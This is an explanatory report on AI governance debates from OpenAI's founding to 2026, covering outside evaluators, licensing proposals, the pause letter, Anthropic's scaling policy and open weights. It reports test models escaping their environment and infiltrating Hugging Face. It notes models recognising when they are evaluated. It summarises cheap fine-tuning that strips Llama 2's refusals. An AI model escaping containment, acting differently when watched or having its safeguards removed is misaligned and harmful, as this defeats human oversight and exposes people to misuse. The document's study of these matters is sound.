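# What leading AI developers and researchers say about oversight, democratic legitimacy and openness

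## The questions in dispute and who answers them

The governance of advanced AI covers the laws, company policies and voluntary agreements that determine who may build the most capable AI systems, what checks those systems must pass, and who is responsible for the damage they do. A few companies, most of them American, build these systems. Since OpenAI was founded in 2015, the companies' leaders and many of the scientists whose research they grew out of have spoken publicly about how society should govern the technology. Several have changed their positions.

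Their statements matter more than company statements usually do, because the law so far requires little of them. As of September 2026 no law required a developer (a company or group that trains such systems) to let outsiders test its work, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), and the European Union's AI Act only recommended it. The US government began a voluntary security review of advanced models in early August 2026, but NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO* (2026) reported a month later that its terms were still unclear. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, gave the administration's view that a company that believes its technology is unsafe can "just stop it", according to NDTV Profit's *Microsoft AI Chief Says China Isn't Excuse To Forego Regulation*.

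KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* noted in November 2026 that the public also depends on the companies for most of what it knows about the risks. So the people best placed to describe the danger are also the ones new rules would bind, along with their competitors. Critics often suspect regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the companies that lawmakers set out to restrain. TheWrap reported in September 2026 that some critics thought proposals from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, would secure the company's lead and hold back smaller rivals. The text of a proposal can rarely settle the charge, since a company can sincerely support a rule that also benefits it.

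### Six questions

Most of the argument falls under six questions, which overlap.

- Outside oversight: who besides the developer may inspect a model, and can they stop it from going ahead?
- Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused: does it fall on the developer, on the business that uses the model, or on the person who misuses it?
- Democratic legitimacy, the standing a decision has because the people it affects had a say in it, directly or through elected bodies: do decisions about advanced AI have any?
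- Evaluation: can tests show what a model can do, how it will behave and whether its safeguards hold?
- Pace: should developers slow down, and would any of them do it alone?
- Open or closed release: should a developer publish a model for anyone to copy, or offer it only through its own service?

### One model, from training to release

Suppose a company wants to build a new general-purpose model, and a pharmacy chain, one of thousands of customers, plans to use it to answer questions about medicines.

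During training, a model processes vast quantities of text and other data, and software adjusts the billions of numbers inside it, called weights, to improve its predictions. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. Frontier models are those that rank among the most capable of their time. People who draft rules need a more precise definition, so they define the class by the computing power used in training or by test scores.

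The question of pace arises before there is anything to test. AI does a growing share of building better AI, a process that researchers call recursive self-improvement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), blamed this process for a drastic speed-up since the summer of 2026. He proposed pacing, which means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development.

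Next the company tests the model, typically by giving it questions or scenarios and analysing the responses. Testers might check whether it invents a dose for a child's fever medicine. Because the same model will serve everybody, they might also check whether it would help a novice make a biological weapon. If it would, the company adds safeguards and tests again before deciding whether to release it. Companies often publish the results in a report called a system card, though NPR found that they can give little detail about how they reached those results.

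Even the people who run such tests disagree about how much they prove. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from a result beyond the specific setting of the test. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has warned that models are becoming so aware of their situation that testers are losing the ability to evaluate them in settings where the models believe nobody is watching. But Mallen also sees fairly strong evidence that current systems do not game their tasks to serve some distant goal, so he evidently thinks testing can establish something.

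Up to this point, the company has evaluated its own models. Outside oversight begins with third-party evaluators, which are public or private bodies that test a developer's models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, is a public evaluator. Private evaluators mostly work on the company's terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days of access to the Astra model before its release, but got four. A voluntary standard in the field lists 20 business days or more as the time an independent evaluation often needs.

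An embedded evaluator is better placed because it has lasting access inside the company, similar to an employee's. Licensing goes further still by requiring official approval before anyone trains or releases a model. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that Amodei favours a version of this, in which a federal agency like the one that oversees aviation could block a release.

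A model can do damage before its release, which is one reason to want evaluators inside the company. AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that models under test had broken out of their confined environment, connected to the internet and infiltrated Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. A check at release would have come too late to prevent this. Amodei therefore wants embedded evaluators to examine the training process as well as finished models.

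The company then decides whether to release the model. In a closed release, the pharmacies can use it only through the developer's own service, and the developer can watch for abuse, change what the model will do, or cut a customer off. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026) gives Meta's Llama and China's DeepSeek models as examples, and notes that the training data and code, which "open source" would strictly require, may stay private. The pharmacies could run an open-weight model on their own machines and adapt it to their work. But someone else could remove its safeguards, and the developer could not recall the copies.

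Some months later the model tells a customer to take a dangerous dose. The family might seek compensation from the developer, the pharmacy chain, or any other firm that had altered the weights in between. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, has compared developers' responsibility with that of carmakers for defective vehicles, according to Asianet Newsable's *Microsoft AI Chief Warns Giving Artificial Intelligence Sense Of 'Rights'*. The comparison fits a closed release better than an open one, because someone other than the developer may have altered an open model before it reached the customer.

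Democratic legitimacy is at issue in several steps. In this story the company decided to train the model, chose the tests and testers, and set the release date, and the pharmacies' customers had no part in those decisions. Amodei writes that "society must have a say" in how people use the technology. Suleyman points to the standards bodies for other trusted products, which involve the public, consumer protection and Congress as well as industry. Americans also disagree about which elected body should decide, because Congress could stop the states from making their own rules on the same matter, which lawyers call preemption.

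### The speakers

Seven company leaders account for most of the statements.

- Dario Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and co-founded Anthropic in 2021. He asks for binding federal rules and, more recently, for a slower pace.
- Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. He published his own plan for regulating frontier models in the summer of 2026.
- Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010. He was chief executive of Google DeepMind when he published his plan that same summer; in August he became its chair and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, as AFP's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026) reported.
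- Elon Musk helped found OpenAI and now runs a competitor, xAI (SpaceXAI in some reports).
- Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive of Meta, for years the best-known American publisher of open weights. At the White House in September 2026 he stressed the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.
- Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind, wants the companies to coordinate on safety and to disclose to third parties how capable their models are, as he told Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*.
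- Jensen Huang is chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that many of the others train on. A slowdown would probably cost him sales.

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell are prominent among those who want strong controls. Hinton and Bengio did much of the early work on neural networks, the technique behind current models. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, and Bengio, at the University of Montreal, has led an international scientific report on AI safety. Russell, at Berkeley, co-wrote the standard textbook on AI.

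Expertise does not settle the matter, though, because leading researchers disagree. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio. Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that he dismisses the fear of human extinction altogether. In November 2026 LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Amodei of exaggerating the dangers to get open models outlawed and stay in control. Amodei had said in July that Anthropic never advocated a ban on open weights. Andrew Ng, who helped found the Google Brain research team and teaches at Stanford, also opposes strong controls and would regulate particular uses of AI rather than the underlying models. Both men have their own companies (LeCun's is AMI Labs), so opponents of regulation can also be suspected of self-interest.

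Company employees also speak as individuals. More than 1,000 people at frontier companies, including Amodei, signed a petition asking the US government to help pace the automation of AI development. Jacob Coxon, who spent three years training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and said that neither company was acting responsibly. He also said that executives express more fear in private than to the press. Employees see things that outsiders cannot, so outsiders have no good way to check their accounts of private conversations.

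### From stated value to completed act

A headline can make an opinion look like a commitment. The scale below ranks statements by how much the speaker has committed to. It doesn't measure whether the speaker is right.

| Step | What the speaker does | What would count against the speaker later |
|---|---|---|
| Stated value | Says what is true or right | Very little, unless conduct plainly contradicts it |
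| Condition | Offers to act if something else happens | The condition comes about and the speaker does nothing |
| Request to government | Asks for a rule | The speaker lobbies against such a rule |
| Promise | Undertakes to do a particular thing | The thing does not happen, or the speaker withdraws the promise |
| Completed act | Has done it | The act turns out smaller than the announcement |

The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026) reports Suleyman's remark that "if we can't align it we should not build it". Aligning a model means making it reliably do what people intend. The remark states a value, but it includes no test for alignment and does not identify any model that Microsoft would give up.

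Conditions come in two kinds. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the more useful kind, in which a developer commits to having certain protections in place if its model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delaying the model if necessary. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published frameworks along these lines by 2024. This kind of condition depends on a fact about the developer's own model, which tests can at least try to establish. The other kind is that other developers do the same. A company may have good reason to set this condition, since slowing down alone could give the lead to a less careful rival, but it can also wait for the others indefinitely.

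A company can easily ask government for something, and outsiders can compare the request with what the company asks for elsewhere. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, issued in June 2026 with a legislative proposal, urged political institutions to move faster. He opposed broad preemption of state law in a later essay, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* by Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi. But in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz relayed a point from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that a draft bill Anthropic shared with Congress would have preempted significant parts of state law. Whether the bill is consistent with Amodei's position depends on what counts as "broad".

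A company can also drop its promises. Calvin's list of complaints includes the third version of Anthropic's safety policy, in which the company dropped its unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei responded with a list of choices that had disadvantaged the company, such as delaying its Mythos model.

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace, and Musk replied on X, "Dario is right," as quoted in The Times of Israel's *Tech bosses Sam Altman and Elon Musk back slowing AI development* (2026). Musk's reply is a stated value. He did not say which part of the long essay he meant, and xAI could have carried on as before without contradicting him.

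In the essay, Anthropic promised to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, whatever its rivals did. The team's job would include reporting incidents and checking that the company kept its safety commitments. Anthropic did not set a starting date or say what the evaluators could publish. Altman replied with a less specific promise that OpenAI "will do the same," with details to follow.

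On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had started its access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR staff had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, and that Anthropic could require narrow redactions but could not veto their findings. Anthropic had therefore acted on its promise 33 days after the essay. In mid-September it had also announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, which NPR described as the first embedded partnership. But in October Anthropic said that its partnerships other than METR's were at an early stage and gave more limited access, so the Accenture announcement is better read as a promise.

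Musk also moved up the scale. On 29 September he signed a voluntary White House accord, along with Amodei, Zuckerberg, Huang and executives of Google and OpenAI (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signatories pledged to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, but Musk's company does not appear to have announced an embedded team since.

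Different parts of Amodei's essay belong on different steps. METR's arrival fulfilled one promise in it. The call to slow the growth of capabilities, which gave the essay its title, is largely conditional. The second step he proposes needs rival companies to join in, with government support, and the third needs agreement with authoritarian states.

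## 2015 to 2023: from founding promises to the first calls for licensing

### OpenAI's founding promises

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit research company, with Altman and Musk as co-chairs and Bengio among its advisers. Its funders committed $1 billion, but the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the first few years. In the launch announcement, OpenAI (2015) said that without financial obligations it could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest.

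Some of the press took this as a promise of complete openness. Higginbotham (2015), in *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center*, reported that OpenAI would make any advances public. OpenAI had promised somewhat less, saying that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code, and that it would share any patents with the world. The announcement did not commit OpenAI to publishing any particular result, and it did not mention model weights.

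The founders also made an exception for safety. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced their text on launch day for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. In that copy, the founders want AI to spread as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's website omits "safely". The original wording suggests that safety limited the promise from the first day, which is a small point in OpenAI's favour against critics who have long accused it of giving up openness for commercial reasons.

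In 2018 OpenAI issued its Charter, a short statement of principles. The company still published most of its research but expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing in the future. The Charter defined the company's goal, artificial general intelligence (AGI), as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

Its most unusual clause said that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. OpenAI feared that developers close to the goal would compete too hard to take precautions. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

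This was a real promise, and keeping it would have required a large sacrifice, but OpenAI kept control of nearly every part of the condition. It would judge whether the rival was careful enough and how close the rival was to building AGI, and it would settle the details case by case. A company that has spent years trying to win has an obvious motive to judge its rival's safety work inadequate. The Charter also committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge, on the grounds that policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. A company can in principle try to lead and still be ready to yield, but yielding becomes harder with each year it spends trying to lead.

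OpenAI was still citing the clause in February 2023, when *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed it among the arrangements that kept the company's incentives in line with a good outcome. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI's new principles dropped the clause in April 2026. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) instead wrote that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. The new wording keeps the idea of cooperation but includes no trigger and no duty to stop competing.

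### GPT-2, one size at a time

The forecast about publishing came true within a year. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word on the text of eight million web pages. Given an opening, it could write a page or more of coherent prose. But it sometimes described fires burning under water, and only about half of its attempts were reasonable even on familiar subjects such as Brexit.

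OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would not release the full model, the training code or the data. It released a technical paper and a much smaller version instead. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. None of these dangers involved a model acting on its own. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and hoped it would gain time, but admitted that it was not sure the decision was right and that other researchers could build the same thing. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, were among those who signed the post.

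Academics who study language processing reacted mostly negatively to OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2, according to Howard (2019) in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*. Some of them said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was holding it back to attract press coverage. EFF, the digital-rights group, left open whether withholding the model was correct but objected that OpenAI had hinted at dangers without backing them up.

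The rest of the release took nine months.

| 2019 | Largest model anyone could download | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Samples of text from all four sizes, to help researchers build detectors; selected partners got access to the two larger models |
| August | 774 million | First report on social impacts, and a template contract for sharing models |
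| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | A detector for GPT-2 text, and a final report |

(Parameters are mostly weights, and more of them generally meant better text.)

In their final report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) presented the four stages as a process that OpenAI had adopted in place of a full release in February. However, the February post contained no such schedule. OpenAI had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, and in May MIT Technology Review described the staged release as a change of stance. OpenAI seems to have developed the plan as the release went on, so later developers who copied it followed a less deliberate process than the report implies.

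During the delay, researchers at Cornell University tested whether people believed the model's output. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reported that 72% of one group found GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from The New York Times, although a person had picked out some of the samples. By November, Cornell had credibility scores for three sizes of model. On a ten-point scale, the 355-million-parameter model got 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Because the full model scored only slightly higher than the 774-million-parameter one, OpenAI was more inclined to release it.

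Detection went less well. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, the company's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text. In August OpenAI had estimated that a system in real use would need at least 99.9%. The gap matters more when synthetic text is rare. If one post in a hundred on a website were synthetic, and the detector also misjudged 5% of genuine posts, it would flag about five genuine posts for every synthetic one.

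The evidence on misuse was mixed. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda, by doing so itself for white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist positions. But OpenAI's staff, who were monitoring public forums, found that almost nobody who discussed misuse acted on it. Those discussing it showed little technical understanding, and by mid-May there were fewer of them. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion to media attention after the announcement, so OpenAI's warning may have created some of the interest that its staff then monitored. They also acknowledged that the monitoring would miss the groups with the most resources and motive to misuse the model, such as those that work for governments, because these groups do not plan on public forums.

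By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2. Students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that they could. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, meant to do the same but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy would no longer work, because a determined group could copy the result.

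Seven years later, in *Our principles*, Altman called the fear about GPT-2's weights "a misplaced worry". He said this was obvious in retrospect, but that the fear had led OpenAI to iterative deployment, the practice of releasing AI in steps so that society can adapt to each one before the next. He is probably right about GPT-2, which soon looked weak beside its successors, but the caution was not necessarily a mistake. OpenAI had to decide before it had the evidence, it could not have taken the weights back, and a nine-month wait for a research model did very little harm.

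In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, and anyone could download the weights from each stage. From GPT-3 in 2020 onward, it offered its leading models only through its own service. Altman credits iterative deployment to the GPT-2 episode, but the practice has mostly been a form of closed release.

After the episode, outsiders quickly noticed that when a developer picks which partners get early access, those partners may hesitate to report bad news for fear of losing access next time. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of large general-purpose models, proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose the partners instead. Nobody set one up, and developers were still choosing most of their own testers in 2026.

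### The pause letter and its critics

Until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, arguments of this kind mostly stayed among researchers. OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Within weeks, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

The institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with Bengio, Russell and others. Bengio and Russell signed it, as did Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Leahy, who by then ran his own AI company. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, and by 5 May there were 27,565. A few researchers at DeepMind signed, but Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not. Some early names were false because the letter had leaked onto social media before the institute could verify who was signing.

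Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a narrower pause than many headlines suggested, as other AI research and the use of existing products could continue. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, with a government moratorium if the companies could not agree quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit, to make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm and public money for safety research. They argued that "unelected tech leaders" should not make decisions of this size.

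The letter also quoted OpenAI's February essay, in which the company had written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit the growth of the computing power they use. "That point is now," the letter said.

The open letter lacked a measure of "more powerful than GPT-4" and a rule for what would happen if six months passed without agreement. The Future of Life Institute addressed both a few days later in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Its staff suggested a limit on the computation used in a training run. They conceded that the wider reforms would take longer than six months, but hoped the pause would build the political will for them. They also thought the companies might privately welcome a pause, since each kept going partly because the others did.

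LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Ng answered the letter in a joint online broadcast in April 2023. LeCun thought that governments should regulate products that reach the public but leave research alone, because slowing research would also delay finding ways to make AI safer. He did not see how the language models of the time could lead to human-level intelligence. Ng mainly argued that only governments could make every team stop, and that having them halt a technology they did not understand would harm competition and set a terrible precedent.

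No leading developer announced a pause. In July, Musk, who had signed the letter calling for one, launched xAI to compete with those developers.

In a September 2026 essay that called for slower progress, Amodei wrote that a pause in 2023 "made little sense" because nobody could have said what to do with the time. He said the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. He compared using them to study the dangers of advanced AI to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that current models have the faults researchers need to study, so an extra year or two would now improve safety a good deal.

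This is a strong argument about laboratory research, but the signatories of 2023 mostly wanted time to set up auditors, regulators and safety standards. These take years to build, and the work could have started with the models of 2023. Amodei writes that more time for public deliberation "is surely a good thing", and that was also true in 2023. Still, six months would not have been enough for any of this, as the institute admitted, and if the pause had ended on schedule with nothing agreed, it might have been harder to ask for another.

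### Altman asks for a licensing agency

On 16 May 2023 Altman testified before a U.S. Senate subcommittee, alongside Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University who had signed the pause letter. Senator John Kennedy asked each of them for two or three specific reforms. The official transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, records Altman's answer.

First, a new agency would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. Second, a model would have to pass specific tests before release. One of his examples was a test of whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet. Third, experts independent of both the company and the agency would audit whether the model met the standards.

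When Senator Jon Ossoff pressed him on which models would need a licence, Altman said the easiest threshold to set was the amount of computing power used in training, though the agency would have to change it as methods improved. He preferred a threshold based on what a model could do, and suggested that the ability to manipulate people's behaviour or beliefs, or to help create new biological agents, might count. The choice affects when a company can tell whether it needs a licence, because it knows roughly how much computing power a model will need before training starts but can't test the model's abilities until later.

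Altman wanted the licence to apply to systems closer to AGI, not to the models that existed then. He also wanted to leave room for start-ups, independent researchers and open-source projects, though even they might need some rules. His three points did not include a duty to disclose training data, which Montgomery and Marcus both wanted.

The other witnesses disagreed with Altman and with each other. Montgomery wanted different rules for different uses of AI, enforced by existing agencies, much as Ng would. Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that this could work for a general-purpose tool, since the same model can write a joke or help with election fraud. Marcus went further than Altman in one respect. He proposed a safety review, like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review for medicines, for any system about to reach roughly 100 million people. He also wanted an agency that could recall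 products after release. GPT-4 would probably have needed a review under his proposal.

Senators also asked about the weaknesses of a licensing agency. Altman said it might slow American companies enough for China to overtake them, and might burden small firms with rules that only a company like his could afford to follow. Marcus added the risk of regulatory capture, in which the agency would appear to act but do little except keep small competitors out. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chair, told the witnesses that if the regulators lacked enough money and scientific expertise, "you guys will run circles around them".

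Critics have suspected ever since that the proposal would lead to regulatory capture. Altman's exemptions are some evidence against this, because he asked for pressure on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. But he also told Senator Cory Booker that having only a few companies at the leading edge had dangers but also benefits, because there would be fewer to watch. Whatever his motives, a licensing requirement would tend to keep the number small, since a newcomer would need a licence just as it became a serious competitor.

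### The comparison with nuclear power

Six days after the hearing, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever extended the idea internationally in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They considered systems dramatically more capable than even AGI, and thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations.

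They wanted a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, to oversee such systems. This international authority would cover any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test systems against safety standards, and restrict their deployment. Inspectors might find the projects by tracking computing power and energy use. Companies could begin by adopting parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries could then put it into law.

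Below the threshold, companies and open-source projects would need no licences or audits. The founders thought existing systems carried risks similar to those of other internet technologies. They wanted the authority to focus on threats to humanity's survival and leave each country to decide what an AI may say.

The nuclear comparison is helpful up to a point. The IAEA's inspectors mostly check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, by counting and measuring a physical substance that is hard to make and hide. Large clusters of chips are somewhat similar, but model weights are not, because they fit on a few disks. The authority OpenAI described would also have more power than the IAEA, which cannot license a reactor or shut one down. The founders did not give a figure for the threshold or explain why rival governments would let inspectors in.

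They also suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how fast capabilities grow each year. The suggestion came only two months after the pause letter. It resembles the pacing that Amodei proposed in 2026, but in 2023 it was one option among several for a later date, and OpenAI did not offer to limit itself.

The three founders believed that people around the world should decide democratically on the limits and default behaviour of AI systems, but admitted that they did not know how to arrange it. They argued that the benefits of superintelligence were too large to forgo, and that stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, which might fail anyway.

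### One sentence on extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio led the signatories, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, none of whom had signed the pause letter, also signed. So did executives from Microsoft and Google, but none from Meta, as the organisers noted in *Statement on AI Extinction*.

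The sentence committed the signatories to no action. It did not mention a regulator, a test or a slowdown, or explain how AI might cause extinction. The organisers had kept it short on purpose. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to open up discussion. A longer text would have lost signatures because the signatories disagreed about how to address the danger.

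In the headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), the Los Angeles Times asked whether the warning was a marketing ploy. A company that says its product could end the world is also telling people that the product is powerful. That could explain why some executives signed the warning, but not why Hinton, who had just left Google, and many academics with nothing to sell signed it too.

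LeCun and Ng both rejected the statement's premise. That October, LeCun told the Financial Times that debating extinction was premature until someone had designed a system that could learn as well as a cat. He also accused companies that asked for regulation of seeking regulatory capture in the name of safety. Ng similarly accused some large companies of spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source models. He thought burdensome licensing would crush innovation without making AI safer. Altman had offered to exempt open-source projects below his threshold, but this was less of a concession than it seemed, because open models were improving and Meta, LeCun's employer, intended to publish more capable ones.

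### Voluntary commitments, and a policy with conditions

The White House got the first written promises on 21 July 2023, when President Biden announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Suleyman, who then ran Inflection, was among the executives who attended. Meta took part even though its executives had not signed the extinction statement.

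The companies agreed to have both employees and outsiders test their models before release, to share information about risks with each other and with governments, and to protect unreleased weights from theft. They also agreed to make it easier for outsiders to report flaws, to publish reports on what their models could and could not do, and to develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images. They promised to research risks to society and to work on problems such as disease and climate change.

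Most of the commitments applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and the others then available. The companies chose their own outside testers, and no tester could block a release. The commitments included no deadlines or penalties. They would last until laws on roughly the same subjects came into force, so the administration presented them as a stopgap. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, joined in September.

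Amodei asked for something firmer a few days later, when he testified with Bengio and Russell before the same Senate subcommittee that had heard Altman. Much of his testimony was about biological weapons. Anthropic had worked with biosecurity experts for six months to find out whether its models could help someone make one. Some of the necessary steps depend on knowledge that is hard to find in textbooks or through a search engine, and the models could already supply some of it, though incompletely and unreliably. Amodei extrapolated from the rate of progress and warned of a substantial risk that the models would be able to supply all of it within two or three years.

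He made three recommendations. The government should secure the supply chain, from chip-making equipment to finished weights, against theft and against misuse by adversaries. New models should have to pass strict safety tests before release, including tests by third parties and by government experts in national security. And because the science of testing was at an early stage, the government should pay to improve it, partly through the National Institute of Standards and Technology. He did not ask for a pause. Compared with Altman, he said less about the agency that would enforce his plan and more about whether anyone yet knew how to run the tests.

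On 19 September 2023 Anthropic applied a version of the same idea to itself, without waiting for Congress, by adopting a Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. Level 1 was for systems that posed no serious risk, such as a chess program. Anthropic put its Claude models at level 2 because they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but gave little practical help beyond what a search engine could provide. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to act autonomously.

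The levels work as if-then rules. While training a new model, Anthropic tests it for dangerous abilities each time the effective computing power, which also counts improvements in method, has grown fourfold. If the tests show that the model would really help someone make a biological weapon, it has reached level 3. Anthropic must then protect the weights well enough to resist thieves such as criminal groups, and it may not release the model until expert testers have tried and failed to get dangerous help from it. If the protections are not ready, Anthropic has to stop training or hold back the release until they are.

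This approach avoids much of the quarrel over the pause letter. People who disagree about how soon a danger will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does, and a developer who expects it never to arrive gives up little by signing. It also answers Amodei's later question about what to do with the time, because the developer has to work on the missing protection.

The policy's weak point is that Anthropic itself wrote the thresholds, ran the tests and judged the results. It had not yet defined level 4, though it promised to do so before its models reached level 3. It also allowed itself to loosen the restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Its board could amend the policy after consulting a trust that Anthropic had set up to represent the public interest. Anthropic could therefore remove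 the duty to stop, and it later did.

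## 2023 to 2026: whether model weights should be released

Anthropic's 2023 policy assumed that a developer could hold a model back until its protections were ready. A developer that publishes the weights can do this only before the release. In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, but within about a week somebody had posted them on a public forum, and Meta could not get them back. That July, Meta published Llama 2 for almost anyone to download, so the dispute that began with GPT-2 now concerned models that businesses wanted to use.

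### What a release changes in practice

An organisation that has downloaded a model can run it without sending data to the developer, keep the same version for as long as it likes, and train it further on its own examples (fine-tuning). A closed service gives customers only the model's answers, but researchers who have downloaded a model can also measure what happens inside the network, or repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model.

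Fine-tuning can also remove the safeguards. Late in training, developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests using relatively little data, and a little more training can undo this. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) describe removing the safeguards from the largest Llama 2 model with one graphics processor and less than $200. Afterwards, the model refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two standard benchmarks. People also get around the safeguards of closed models, but the developers of those models can still intervene.

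Outsiders who download a model's weights can test what it does, but without a description of its training data they have trouble finding out where it learned to do it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the description of training data that the formal definition of open source requires.

### The case for openness

Zuckerberg made the best-known case for releasing weights in a public letter that accompanied Llama 3.1 in July 2024. He argued, in the passage quoted in LWN's *Zuckerberg*, that open source would spread the benefits of AI more widely and keep power from being "concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies". He expected open models to overtake closed ones as Linux had overtaken closed versions of Unix. He answered the objection that China would benefit by arguing that its spies could probably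 steal the weights of closed models anyway, so secrecy would mostly deprive universities and small firms of access.

Mark Zuckerberg openly acknowledged that releasing model weights served Meta's interests. Apple's rules for the iPhone had limited what Meta could build, and he did not want to depend on a competitor again. Meta also did not rely on selling access to its models for income, so it lost much less by giving them away than OpenAI would have.

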